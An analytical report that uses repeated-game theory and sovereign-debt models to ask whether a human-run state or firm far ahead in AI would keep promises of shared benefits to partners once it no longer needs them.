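# Reputation and promise-keeping by an AI leader that no longer needs its partners

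## How reputation makes a promise worth keeping

A state or firm that is ahead in artificial intelligence still depends on others while it builds its lead. It may need a foreign manufacturer to keep selling it advanced chips. It may want a rival government to hold back its own AI projects or let inspectors into its data centres. In exchange, the state or firm that is ahead can offer a share of the technology's later benefits, such as money, access to the finished systems, or a say in how people use them. In this report, the *leader* is the state or firm with the most advanced AI, and a *partner* is any state, firm or group that cooperates with the leader now in return for a promised benefit later.

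No court can fully enforce this bargain. If the leader is a government, no judge stands above it. If it is a company, contract law covers part of the deal, but "a share of later gains" is hard for a judge to measure, and the judge works for a state that may prefer its own company to win. So the partner needs another reason to expect the leader to keep its promise. The usual one is reputation, since a leader that cheats will find nobody willing to deal with it again. Treaties and much ordinary business depend on that threat, and it works well enough that people rarely ask what it consists of. A very large lead in AI makes the question urgent, because the threat works only against a leader that still wants something from somebody.

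The leader here is always an organisation that humans run. Promises among AI systems, or between AI systems and people, are a related subject. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of forming credible commitments, trust and reputation as one of seven risk factors.

### Why meeting again matters

The standard tool for this problem is the *repeated game*, a model in which the same parties meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's past choices. The game is usually the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In the version that the political scientist Axelrod made famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns more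 points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet only once both defect and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated.

When two players expect to meet again, one player's choice today can change how the other behaves tomorrow. How much that matters depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a benefit next period is worth today. At δ = 0.95, a payment of 100 next year is worth 95 now. Political scientists call the weight of expected later dealings on today's choice the *shadow of the future*, after an image of Axelrod's.

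An example of his gives a feel for it. Suppose the other player uses tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and afterwards copying whatever its opponent did last. If each round is worth 90 percent of the one before, cooperating throughout earns a total of 30 points. Defecting throughout earns 14, a single prize of 5 and then a long run of 1s. Alternating between the two earns 26.3. Now let each round be worth only 30 percent of the one before. Cooperating earns 4.3, defecting throughout earns 5.4, and alternating earns 5.5. The opponent and the points per round are the same in both cases, and yet the best policy has gone from steady cooperation to exploitation. (The players must also not know which round is the last, or cooperation can unravel from the end back to the beginning.)

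The *folk theorem*, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes how much cooperation repetition can support. Roughly, if the players care enough about the future, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. Everyone sticks to the agreed behaviour until somebody deviates, and then the others punish the deviator. If δ is close enough to 1, the deviator's losses over the following rounds outweigh what it gained by deviating.

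A threat like that works only if the injured side would carry it out. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a credible threat in which, after any breach, the players permanently return to how they would play if they met only once. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect from then on. Since defecting is already the best reply to a defector, the punisher loses nothing by punishing. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, restate Friedman's result and prove stronger ones. They show that with two players, the folk theorem still holds when players discount future payoffs, even if every threat must be credible, and that the punishment need last only a fixed number of rounds.

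The theorem establishes that patient players can cooperate, but leaves open whether they will. Axelrod proved that always defecting is also stable, however much the future counts, because nobody gains by being the only cooperator.

The worst the others could force on an AI leader is the outcome it can secure on its own even if everyone resists. The more its systems let it do alone, the higher this floor rises, and the fewer promises that require a sacrifice would still leave it better off than the floor.

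In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the discount factor δ is below one half, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect every time. At exactly one half, permanent cooperation becomes an equilibrium. There is no intermediate range in which cooperation gradually weakens, so a partner watching a leader's incentives erode may see the leader cooperate fully until it stops cooperating altogether.

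### The keeping condition, step by step

The bargain between a leader and its partner is a little simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the partner moves first. In each period the partner supplies something worth *v* to the leader, such as a year's supply of chips or a year of restraint. The leader then either delivers what it promised, which lowers its payoff by *c*, or does not. If it does not, the partner never supplies anything again, which is Friedman's permanent punishment applied to a trade.

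Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980) gives a rule for agreements with no outsider to detect violations or assess damages. A party stops honoring such an agreement if and only if its current gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. Applying this rule to the leader's numbers takes four steps.

1. At the moment of decision the leader already has this period's *v*, so that drops out of the comparison. Breaking the promise saves it *c*.
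2. Keeping the promise preserves a net gain of v − c in every later period. The next one is worth δ(v − c) today, the one after that δ²(v − c), and so on. The whole series adds up to δ(v − c)/(1 − δ).
3. The leader therefore gains by keeping its promise when c ≤ δ(v − c)/(1 − δ).
4. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives c − δc ≤ δv − δc. The δc cancels, and what remains is **c ≤ δv**.

By giving up *c* today, the leader gets the partner's next delivery, worth *v*, one period later, and then faces the same choice again.

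Suppose v = 10, c = 6 and δ = 0.95. Then δv is 9.5, which is more than 6, so the promise holds. The long form gives the same result. The leader nets 4 per period, which from the next period on is worth 76 today, and breaking the promise would forfeit that to save 6. With v and c unchanged, the leader would gain by breaking the promise only if it were impatient enough that δ fell below 0.6.

The formula leaves out the harm that a breach does to the partner, the size of the partner's sacrifice, and the justice of its claim. Even if a partner gave up its whole AI programme, its hold over the leader is limited to what its *next* contribution is worth to the leader.

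The formula also makes the real bargain look safer than it is, because it assumes the leader pays every period. In the opening case, the partners cooperate now and collect later, so the leader's debt grows. Suppose the leader pays nothing for several years, then owes all the arrears at once, and pays annually after that. With the same numbers, future dealings are worth 76 to the leader on the day the bill arrives. It still gains by paying twelve years of arrears, which come to 72, but does better to walk away from thirteen years, which come to 78. Axelrod observes that businesses prefer to collect payment for large orders in phases, as deliveries go out, for much the same reason.

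Slow detection has a similar effect. A partner can only respond to a breach it has noticed, and a share of somebody else's AI profits is hard to audit. If the partner needs two periods to notice, the leader collects an extra delivery without giving anything in return, and the condition becomes c ≤ δ²v. Each further period of delay multiplies the right-hand side by δ. With the numbers above, the promise is still worth keeping at a delay of nine periods but not at ten.

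### Adding the ending risk and the onlookers

The argument so far assumes that the relationship never ends. Axelrod says the future counts for less than the present because people prefer their benefits early, and because there is always some chance that the players will not meet again, as when one of them moves away, dies or goes bankrupt. He combines both reasons into one number. For an AI leader, they are better kept separate, because a growing lead changes the chance that the relationship stops mattering but need not make the leader less patient.

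Let the *ending risk*, *h*, be the chance in each period that the leader stops being affected by anything its partner does. The next delivery arrives, and matters, only with probability 1 − h, so the condition becomes c ≤ δ(1 − h)v. What happens after the ending doesn't affect the condition, since the leader will then be just as well off whether or not it kept its word. If h is 0.1 per year, the right-hand side falls from 9.5 to 8.55, and the promise still holds if the leader keeps up with its obligations each year. But the future is now worth about 23.6 to the leader instead of 76, so it gains by clearing three years of arrears and loses by clearing four.

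People already behave this way toward partners who won't be around much longer. In an account Axelrod quotes, when a manufacturer starts to fail, even its best customers stop paying for goods they have received, claiming defects or late delivery. The unpaid bills sell at a very large discount. The customers are presumably as honest as they were a year earlier, but they no longer expect to need that supplier.

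The manufacturer's customers lose interest because it is collapsing. An AI leader would instead lose interest because it had grown so strong that its partner no longer mattered. The extreme case is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can get its way and stay ahead whatever others do. Analysts dispute whether AI could give anyone such a lead, but a leader that had one would have no later dealings to weigh against *c*. Axelrod assumes from the start that no player can eliminate the other or run away from the interaction. That is reasonable for senators or neighbouring firms, but it may not hold for an AI leader.

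The last term covers everyone else. Other states, customers, investors and would-be allies may watch how the leader treats its partner and hold back something of their own after a breach. Let *w* be what they would withhold each period. It adds to what the leader protects by paying, and the full *keeping condition* is:

**c ≤ δ(1 − h)(v + w)**

If onlookers would withhold 2 per period and h is still 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.855 × 12, or 10.26, so the onlookers more than make up for the ending risk. The formula assumes that the leader outgrows the onlookers and the partner at the same moment, but it may outgrow the onlookers earlier or later.

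| Term | Meaning | Base value |
|---|---|---|
| c | what keeping the promise costs the leader each period | 6 |
| v | what the partner's cooperation is worth to the leader each period | 10 |
| δ | what a benefit next period is worth today | 0.95 |
| h | chance each period that the partner stops mattering to the leader | 0 |
| w | what onlookers would withhold each period after a breach | 0 |

Each later section changes one term of this condition. The worry behind them all is old. Telser's (1987) book chapter *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, which shares its title with his article, opens with Machiavelli's advice that a wise prince should break his word once keeping it would hurt him and "the reasons which made him bind himself" have gone. In the formula, those reasons are *v*, *w*, and the chance that the leader will still care about them.

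### What the word "reputation" covers

People often use "reputation" for three different mechanisms: retaliation by the wronged partner, the reactions of onlookers, and what conduct reveals about character. A large lead affects them in different ways.

Retaliation, the *v* in the formula, doesn't depend on anyone else seeing the breach. The partner notices it and stops supplying, which Telser points out is its only recourse in a self-enforcing agreement. Strictly speaking, reputation plays no part in this, and Axelrod's basic model excludes any information about how a player has treated third parties. Cooperation still appears, sometimes between enemies. On quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War, British and German units that faced each other for long periods deliberately avoided doing much harm, as long as the other side did the same. One British officer wrote that the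 French troops he relieved had a code with the enemy under which they fired two shots for every one that came over, and never fired first. In a condensed version of the book, Axelrod concludes that the foundation of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship." An AI leader's lead threatens that durability, which is bad for its partners.

Here *w* represents the reactions of onlookers. Axelrod's example is Britain's decision to retake the Falkland Islands after the Argentine invasion, from which Spain could draw conclusions about Gibraltar and China about Hong Kong. Governments sometimes give such conclusions great weight. In 1965, as the United States was deciding whether to commit major combat forces to Vietnam, the senior Pentagon official John McNaughton assigned percentages to American aims there in a secret memo. He gave 70 percent to avoiding a humiliating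 defeat that would hurt the country's reputation as a guarantor, 20 to keeping the territory out of Chinese hands, and 10 to a better and freer life for the South Vietnamese. These percentages are one official's judgment, not measurements, but they suggest that *w* can be several times larger than the stake in the dispute itself.

Axelrod argues, though, that the most profitable reputation is that of a bully, who takes as much as the other side will bear and tolerates no defection in return. Other players normally prevent anyone from acquiring this reputation by retaliating against the attempt. As a leader has less to fear from retaliation, it has less reason to prefer a reputation for keeping its word.

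Past conduct also reveals a party's character, which economists model as uncertainty about a player's type. Fudenberg and Maskin describe work by Kreps, Wilson, Milgrom and Roberts in which players allow some small probability that an opponent truly prefers to act in a way that looks irrational, such as honouring a deal when cheating would pay. A self-interested player then has a reason to act like that type to maintain the belief. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that, by changing which kind of irrationality the players suspect, a theorist can support every outcome the folk theorem allows, however small the probability of that irrationality. The approach therefore predicts little until someone specifies which irrational type people actually have in mind.

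The keeping condition does not include character. A leader that keeps its word on principle is attractive to a partner because it will pay even after the condition fails. But while the condition holds, a principled leader and a calculating one both pay on time, so ten years of punctual payments are consistent with either. With the base numbers, the calculating leader pays 6 to protect something worth 9.5, and its partner learns almost nothing about what it will do when the 9.5 is gone. Better evidence would come from times when the leader could have profited by breaking a promise but kept it, though outsiders will often struggle to recognise these because they cannot see what the leader thought it stood to lose.

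## When a decisive advantage ends the game

If the ending risk *h* reaches 1, the right-hand side of the keeping condition is zero, no matter how much the partner supplies or how closely onlookers watch. The leader then does best by keeping only the promises that require no sacrifice.

The leader breaks its promise some way before that. With the base numbers, it gains by paying as long as 6 ≤ 9.5(1 − h), so it stops once h exceeds about 37 percent a year. At a steady 37 percent, the average wait for the end is less than three years, so a leader would still pay this year's instalment even if it expected to be free of its partner that soon. Greater patience raises the threshold only slightly, to 40 percent for a leader that doesn't discount the future at all.

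The threshold is much lower when the leader owes arrears, because the value of all future dealings shrinks quickly as h rises.

| Years of instalments due at once | Highest yearly ending risk at which the leader still gains by paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% |
| 3 | 13.9% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

A partner that has waited ten years for its share is therefore relying on the leader seeing almost no chance of outgrowing its need for partners. These figures also cover only promises that come due before the game ends. A share of AI's later benefits may come due mostly after that, when the formula gives the leader no reason to keep its promise.

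### Does a kept promise count for anything afterwards?

These results assume that the leader's payoff after the end does not depend on whether it kept its word. To see how much rests on this, let *D* be how much better off a leader that kept its promises up to the end would be afterwards, compared with one that broke them. With probability h the end comes next period, and the leader collects D instead of the partner's delivery. The condition becomes:

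**c ≤ δ[(1 − h)v + hD]**

If D is zero, this is the earlier condition without onlookers. If D is at least 6.3 with the base numbers, the leader gains by paying at any h, even when it is certain to win next year. The claim that victory ends the game therefore depends on D being small.

Patell and Guest (2026) give the fullest argument for this view in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning not to threaten their survival as states, if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Such a promise usually rests on audience costs, which a government or firm suffers with its own public or with foreign observers when it breaks its word. Foreign observers impose these costs through repeated dealings, so they need future dealings to do it. A state with a decisive advantage might outgrow the international system or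 care less how others treat it, and the costs could then become negligible.

Patell and Guest think a leader with a decisive advantage would still lose something by breaking its promise. A state that tramples its rivals has to rule as a tyrant and gives up the chance to pull ahead peacefully and be admired for it, so D in the formula is positive. They think this loss alone is probably too small to make the promise credible, but the promise they consider requires giving up world dominance. A promise to hand over a modest share of profits would be credible with a much smaller D.

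The underlying difficulty has been called the *power shift problem*. A signal the leader sends today has to be evidence of how it will behave once it is far less constrained, and a penalty that looks heavy now must still look heavy then. If AI makes the leader's economy many times larger, a sum that would now hurt it could become trivial.

Their appendix models this as a small game. The future leader may be restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It first makes a public promise, with a penalty for breaking it. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the leader gets its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader holds back only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from dominance.

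An aggressive leader makes the same promise as a restrained one, because it also wants to avoid a preventive war and has more to gain from avoiding it. The basic version of the game has no equilibrium in which the two types behave differently at the start. Sacrifices don't help if the leader bears the same loss whatever it does later, since an aggressive leader will accept that loss too and wait. This is a formal counterpart of the point that years of punctual payments reveal little about what a leader will do once it no longer needs its partners.

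The same reasoning applies to promises to share benefits. If a leader's AI systems could give it new weapons, enormous wealth and immunity to retaliation, it could abandon any earlier commitment without suffering consequences. A partner that foresees this may refuse a deal that both sides would have liked.

### Reputation when the game can end for good

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a party tries to build a reputation but may not be around long enough to benefit from it. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, Luo (2025) models one long-lived player who meets new short-lived players every period. The actions of all the players affect the chance that the game ends permanently. The short-lived players believe there is some chance that the long-lived player is a committed type who always follows the same policy.

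Without exit, a patient player gains by imitating a type that always follows a fixed policy, because the losses from teaching the others to expect that policy are negligible when spread over a long enough future. With exit, the game may end before the others learn to expect it. In Luo's model, the long-lived player does not discount the future at all, and everyone sees its actions perfectly. He shows that for suitable survival probabilities, some equilibria still give this player a payoff close to zero, even though a very high payoff is also achievable in the same game.

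Reputation regains its value when two conditions hold together. First, the long-lived player must care enough about the future, after accounting for the risk of exit, to prefer following the committed policy over taking its best short-term action. Second, the short-lived players' actions must depend only on their beliefs about who they are facing. This rules out equilibria that reward the long-lived player later for revealing today that it is uncommitted, even though revealing this will probably end the game. Under both conditions, the long-lived player follows the committed policy in every period and gets the payoff it would get if everyone knew it was committed.

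His main example is a shop chain that faces one would-be competitor after another. Once a competitor has entered, the chain earns more that day by accommodating it than by fighting it. But if accommodation is likely enough to make the chain lose its market for good, then in the equilibrium that meets the second condition the chain always fights, and nobody enters.

The lesson about patience also applies to an AI leader. The keeping condition multiplies the discount factor δ by 1 − h, where h is the risk that the game ends, so a perfectly patient leader (δ = 1) facing a 50 percent ending risk values the next delivery at half its worth.

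The rest of the model fits an AI leader poorly, because exit in the model is a disaster for the long-lived player, whose payoff afterward is zero. The chain loses its market, and in another of Luo's examples dissidents overthrow a government. A high risk of exit can therefore *improve* behaviour in the shop example, since the chain fights to survive. For an AI leader the game ends in victory, so it has no such reason to behave well and may want to bring the end closer.

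Whether that makes the leader more or less reliable depends on how a breach affects its progress. Suppose winning is worth 100 more to the leader than carrying on without its partner, and breaking the promise changes the yearly chance of winning by Δ. The breach then brings an extra gain of δ × Δ × 100. If the leader spends the savings on its own research and Δ is 5 percentage points, the extra gain is 4.75. By keeping the promise, the leader now in effect gives up 10.75 a year, and the base leader breaks it even when h is very low.

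But the partner may be supplying the chips or the restraint that keeps the leader ahead. Losing that help would delay victory, so Δ could just as well be minus 5 points. What the leader effectively gives up by keeping the promise then drops to 1.25, and it gains by keeping it until h is close to 87 percent. A leader that badly wants to win and needs its partner to do so may keep its promises reliably until it succeeds. Patell and Guest describe the same pattern in an aggressive state that feigns restraint and bides its time.

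### Whether such an advantage can arise

The argument so far shows what follows if the end comes. Analysts disagree sharply about whether it can.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects claims that a decisive advantage can end the game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, holds that if AI systems rapidly improve their successors, a lead of only months could be decisive, even against a nuclear-armed rival. Joel Predd of RAND, the American research institute, sets out the idea that beyond a certain point a leader could keep its lead indefinitely or widen it. The second claim matters more for promises, because the condition for keeping them fails permanently only if the lead lasts.

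Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), doubt that the leader in AI will gain a decisive advantage. They argue that very advanced AI might well give its owner such an advantage over a rival with today's systems, but that the rival will probably be only slightly behind. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can use the leader's own models. They also expect states that fear subjugation to resort to sabotage and even physical attack before the lead becomes decisive.

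A second group of sceptics looks at retaliation. To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed state, the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from a counterstrike to a level it could accept. Patell and Guest say this would require many demanding technical conditions to hold, citing a RAND collection by Jim Mitre and colleagues, an essay by Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, and a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. By their account, Coates concludes that powerful AI alone would be unlikely to produce such an advantage. Winter-Levy and Lalwani leave more open. They told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if AI did undermine nuclear deterrence, a state could become unrivalled in its ability to coerce others, and that the question is whether AI will provide that ability. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, thinks a large lead could provide it.

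The military dispute is less important for many partners. A firm that makes chips, or a small state that joined a safety agreement, has no nuclear weapons, and even a partner that has them would hardly use them to collect a share of profits. The promise loses its support once the leader no longer needs either the partner or the onlookers who care about the promise, which is a much weaker condition than being able to dominate everyone.

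Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in 2025 that a country could dominate by growing faster than the rest, without attacking anyone. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) reports this argument and presents a RAND model of when it would work. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware that runs it. It assumes that AI can fully replace human labour.

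A lead in the model either fades or feeds itself, and there are three ways for it to feed itself:

- Better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, which is what people usually mean by an *intelligence explosion*.
- Use improves the technology, and better technology spreads use. This widens the gap if the strengths of the two feedbacks, multiplied together, exceed the product of the rates at which leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases the two products are 0.81 and 0.04, and the leader pulls away. In another they are 0.005 and 0.0625, and the follower catches up.
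- The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it run more AI and earn more.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with widely varying assumptions. In about a fifth of the runs, the forces pulling the blocs together were stronger than those pushing them apart. In about half, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. The blocs also diverged in the remaining runs, but on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer by year 20, too small a gap to end the follower's bargaining power. Lengthening the initial head start from three months to two years barely changed how often the blocs converged, but it made extreme gaps more common.

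These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for the number that governs whether an intelligence explosion occurs. He drew it evenly from between −0.30 and 0.50, where anything above zero counts as an explosion, so more than six runs in ten were set to have one from the start. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included an explosion. The upper end of the range rests on rough guesses, for instance that a quarter of the leader's speed-up would survive imitation by rivals. The exercise does show that the outcome depends heavily on whether a lead in AI quality tends to fade or to reinforce itself, which nobody has yet measured between countries.

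With an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold income gap took about ten years on average to appear. A constant risk with an average wait of ten years corresponds to an h of 0.1, at which the base leader still pays its yearly instalments. Economic dominance on this timescale would therefore leave a long period in which promises still had some support. The partner's real situation is somewhat worse, because a steadily widening gap is more like an approaching date than a constant risk. However, a hundredfold income gap doesn't by itself mean that the leader has stopped needing what a particular partner sells.

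### When the leader isn't sure it has won

The leader would have to judge for itself whether the game had ended, though the formula so far assumes it would know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to expect that judgement to be hard. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, and assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's cyberattack has already compromised it. The paper also reports the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived, and the political scientist James Fearon's argument that even a superintelligent attacker would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

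Suppose the leader thinks it has probably won, but gives some probability *p* that the partner still matters. If the leader expects never to find out, *p* takes the place of 1 − h, and the condition for it to keep paying is 6 ≤ 9.5*p*. The leader must therefore think it at least 63 percent likely that it has *not* won, so a small doubt would not be enough.

The answer changes a great deal if the leader expects to learn within a year whether the partner still matters, because it can pay one more instalment and then decide again. If the partner does still matter, the relationship it has preserved is worth 76 with the base numbers, so paying 6 is worthwhile if the chance of this is about 8 percent or more. If the leader would still face an ending risk of 10 percent a year after learning this, the relationship is worth only about 26 and the required chance rises to 23 percent, still far below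 63 percent.

A leader that is unsure whether it still needs its partners can have a strong reason to keep its promises if it will find out soon, because it can always break them next year but may not be able to repair a breach. This restraint weakens as the evidence comes in, so the partner receives only another instalment or two of what it was promised.

The leader may instead be sure that it is dominant now but unsure for how long. Patell and Guest point out that a decisive advantage might be temporary, with rivals eventually catching up or finding strengths elsewhere. If partners remember how the leader treated them, a leader that broke its promises would be without the relationship when it needed them again. With the base numbers, and no other ending risk, a leader that expects to need its partner again within nine years does better to keep paying throughout. If it expects to wait ten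 years or more, it does better to stop. This makes the large assumption that a currently unbeatable state cannot use those years to make its advantage permanent.

In all these cases, the leader acts on its belief about whether it has won. A leader that has won but isn't sure of it will keep its promises, which is good for its partners. A leader that wrongly believes it has won will break its promise and later discover that it still needed its partners. The second mistake is at least as easy to make, since Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to reach different conclusions from the same uncertain evidence, and warn that two sides could go to war with each thinking it had a good chance of winning.

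A leader unsure whether it still needed to pay a partner could also run a test. It could pay one instalment late, or slightly short, and see whether the partner's response harmed the leader. A partner that let this pass to preserve good relations would give the leader reason to think it no longer needed to pay.

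## When the leader can replace what its partners supply

A promise can fail even if the game never ends. With the base numbers, the leader pays 6 a year to protect a delivery worth 9.5 today. If the value of that delivery, *v*, falls from 10 to 6, the leader is paying 6 to protect 5.7 and gains by stopping. The promise fails once *v* drops below about 6.3.

*v* can fall even if the partner's goods are as good as ever. It measures how much worse off the leader would be without them, so it depends on the leader's next best option. If a year's supply of foreign chips earns the leader 100 and it has no other source, *v* is 100. If the leader later learns to make equally good chips at home for 6 a year, *v* drops to 6, although the foreign chips still earn 100. Advanced AI could lower that replacement cost by designing the chips, running the factories or doing the work of foreign engineers. A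 partner that tracks only the quality of its own product would miss the change.

### Why a borrower that can save will default

The closest formal result comes from the study of government debt. No court can force a sovereign state to repay foreign lenders, yet lenders kept lending to states throughout the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In 1981 the economists Eaton and Gersovitz explained this by reputation. A state that defaults loses access to future loans, which would let it spend steadily when its income fluctuates and invest before it has saved enough. The keeping condition follows the same logic, with the next loan as *v*.

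In *Sovereign Debt* (1988, published in a journal in 1989), Bulow and Rogoff argued that this explanation cannot work for a small country. They assume that a defaulter can still hold assets abroad and buy insurance if it pays in advance. The defaulter pays now and later receives a sum that depends on events, such as a larger one after a bad harvest. The seller has no reason to refuse even a notorious defaulter, because the defaulter never owes it anything.

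1. Suppose lenders do rely on reputation, and the country owes them something. The debt is worth the expected present value of the country's future net repayments.
2. The debt cannot exceed the value of everything the country will ever produce, so it has a ceiling, some highest fraction of that value that it ever reaches.
3. When the debt is close to this ceiling, the country stops paying. It puts part of the money it would have repaid into prepaid contracts that pay out whenever the lenders would have helped.
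4. The fund it needs is equal to the gap between the debt it would have had and the ceiling. The gap is small at first, so the fund is cheap to start, and it is never negative, so the country never needs to borrow again.
5. The country now has the same protection as before and spends less on it every year. Lenders foresee this and don't lend in the first place.

Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe gave a simpler version in 1997 in the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review*. In their model, a government has a project that needs 1 unit of investment and pays off every second year. Suppose the payoff is 1.5 and the discount factor is 0.95, so a loan of 1 costs about 1.05 to repay. An honest government repays the loan and keeps about 0.45 each time. A government that defaults keeps the whole 1.5, deposits 0.95 with a Swiss banker, and gets back 1 a year later, which pays for the next project. It consumes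 0.55 each time and never needs to borrow again.

Here the government does better by defaulting at any discount factor below 1, however patient it is, whereas in the keeping condition a patient enough leader pays whenever *v* exceeds *c*. The results differ because the government uses the money it owes to buy its independence, so after one missed payment it no longer needs the lenders.

An AI leader with large arrears could do something similar. The leader that owes twelve years of instalments, 72 in all, pays because future dealings are worth 76. Suppose it could build a plant that would supply the same 10 a year from next year, at a running cost of 7. This is more than the 6 a year the partner asks for, but the plant's output would be worth 57 to the leader after running costs, while keeping the promise is worth only 4 after paying the arrears. The leader therefore does better to break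 its promise and build whenever the plant costs less than 53. It can pay for the plant out of the 72 it owes, so the longer a partner waits for its share, the more it is in effect lending the leader to replace it.

Bulow and Rogoff also conclude that lenders who can hurt a defaulter directly, by seizing its foreign assets or obstructing its trade, can lend up to the expected value of that harm, and that a good repayment record adds nothing. They cite historical work by Eichengreen and by Lindert and Morton, who found that poor countries' access to credit had depended on their trade and income, and apparently not on past repayment. They add that when a country can't easily replace a lender, its debt can be as large as the real cost of switching to another. They thought this cost was small for most borrowers, because one bank's money is as good as another's. It could be large for an AI leader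 whose partner makes something few others can, and in that case it is the leader's *v*.

### Where the replacement comes from

In Bulow and Rogoff's model, a borrower that defaults needs a safe place to put its money. *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1995) removes that safe place by assuming that nobody can commit to anything, including the defaulter's new bankers. If a borrower defaults on one lender and places its money with another, the second lender can keep the money. The second lender isn't safe either, because the other lenders have a reason to lure the borrower away with a better deal. Kletzer and Wright call this cheating a cheater, and they show that it can sustain lending without outside enforcement, even among many competing lenders.

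Their punishments are also more believable than a permanent break, which both sides would want to call off once it had started. The defaulter receives nothing until it accepts new terms that give the lender the whole gain from the relationship, so the lender is glad to carry out the punishment.

Kletzer and Wright's reply helps a partner whose AI leader might switch suppliers, but it helps much less if the leader becomes self-sufficient. If the leader drops one foreign supplier for another, it has to trust the new one, and the new one has to worry that the leader will soon be lured away again. This problem disappears if the leader builds its own automated factories. Kletzer and Wright assume a good that nobody can store and a borrower whose income goes up and down beyond its control, so the borrower cannot provide for itself. Advanced AI might enable the leader to do so.

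Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2009), in *Bubbles and Self‐Enforcing Debt*, keep the original punishment, in which a defaulter loses only the ability to borrow, but study a whole economy of such borrowers. They show that in equilibrium, debt limits must let each borrower exactly roll over what it owes, covering old debts with new ones. A borrower that can do this forever never has to make net repayments, so it never gains by defaulting. Bulow and Rogoff rule this out by assuming that the country's future income has a finite present value, an assumption that fails if interest rates are too low relative to growth.

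This kind of debt has value because someone else will always take it over, like an asset in a bubble. A partner could benefit from a similar claim on an AI leader if the partner could resell it. Such a claim would do little for a partner that wants the systems themselves or a say in how people use them, because the leader would eventually have to deliver those.

Cole and Kehoe accept Bulow and Rogoff's proof for a country whose only relationship is with its lenders. But governments depend on trust in other dealings too. In their example, the government also hires workers and pays them after they have done the work, and the workers refuse to work for a government that has defaulted on anyone. Suppose the government in the project above employs one unit of labour, and each worker produces 1.5 and earns 1. Defaulting on both the loan and the wages saves it about 2.05 but loses it future labour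 worth 9.5, so it repays. If it employs only a tenth as much labour, defaulting saves it 1.15 and loses it 0.95, so it stops repaying.

Not every additional relationship helps. A second group of lenders who also cut off a defaulter would double both its losses and its gains from default, leaving its decision unchanged. Cole and Kehoe also give the example of several countries building a single space station, where good relations lose their value when the work is finished. For a debt to hold, the other relationship must stay valuable forever. They also note that the same model allows an equilibrium in which the workers ignore the default and carry on. In *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1997), distrust does spread, because a government that looks untrustworthy in one relationship looks untrustworthy in the rest.

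The labour relationship in this example is a form of *w*, what onlookers would withhold. Even if onlookers would withhold it, which is a separate question, the threat protects the promise only while the AI leader still needs them. A government's default on a loan doesn't make its workers any less useful. But AI that can replace a supplier's engineers can probably replace many other people's engineers too, so the relationships that might have protected the promise could lose their value at around the same time.

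### When the partner has already delivered

A partner can lose its leverage over the leader once it has delivered what it had to offer, even if nobody learns to replace it. The economist Raymond Vernon described this in 1971 as the *obsolescing bargain*. A foreign mining company can ask for good terms before it digs a mine. Once the mine is built, the company cannot move it, and the host government can raise taxes, demand new terms or seize it. The *v* in the keeping condition counts only future deliveries, so a sunk investment does not protect the partner.

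Some of what partners give an AI leader is a flow, such as a yearly supply of chips. Other contributions, such as training data, technical know-how or a data centre on the leader's territory, are more like the mine, because the leader keeps them after the partner has handed them over. A rival's restraint falls somewhere in between, since it benefits the leader each year, but only until the rival is too far behind for its efforts to matter.

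*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1994) models this problem, and a 1990 version of the paper includes evidence on how often it arose. It cites a count by Kobrin that governments in 76 developing countries forced at least 1,535 foreign firms to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976. By book value, these firms made up 4.4 percent of the foreign-owned stock in those countries. It also cites an estimate by Williams that governments took nearly 20 percent of all foreign assets without compensation between 1956 and 1972, mostly in Cuba, though other economists cite the same study for a figure of about 11 percent. There were no major expropriations in the ten years after 1978.

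So outright seizure was the exception, even though hosts could have seized most of these investments. They may have held back because they wanted the next investment. But these counts leave out milder breaches. Britain changed its basic tax rate on North Sea oil several times, raising it from 45 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1982, and nobody counts that as expropriation. An AI leader could also break its promises quietly, such as by granting access late or on narrower terms.

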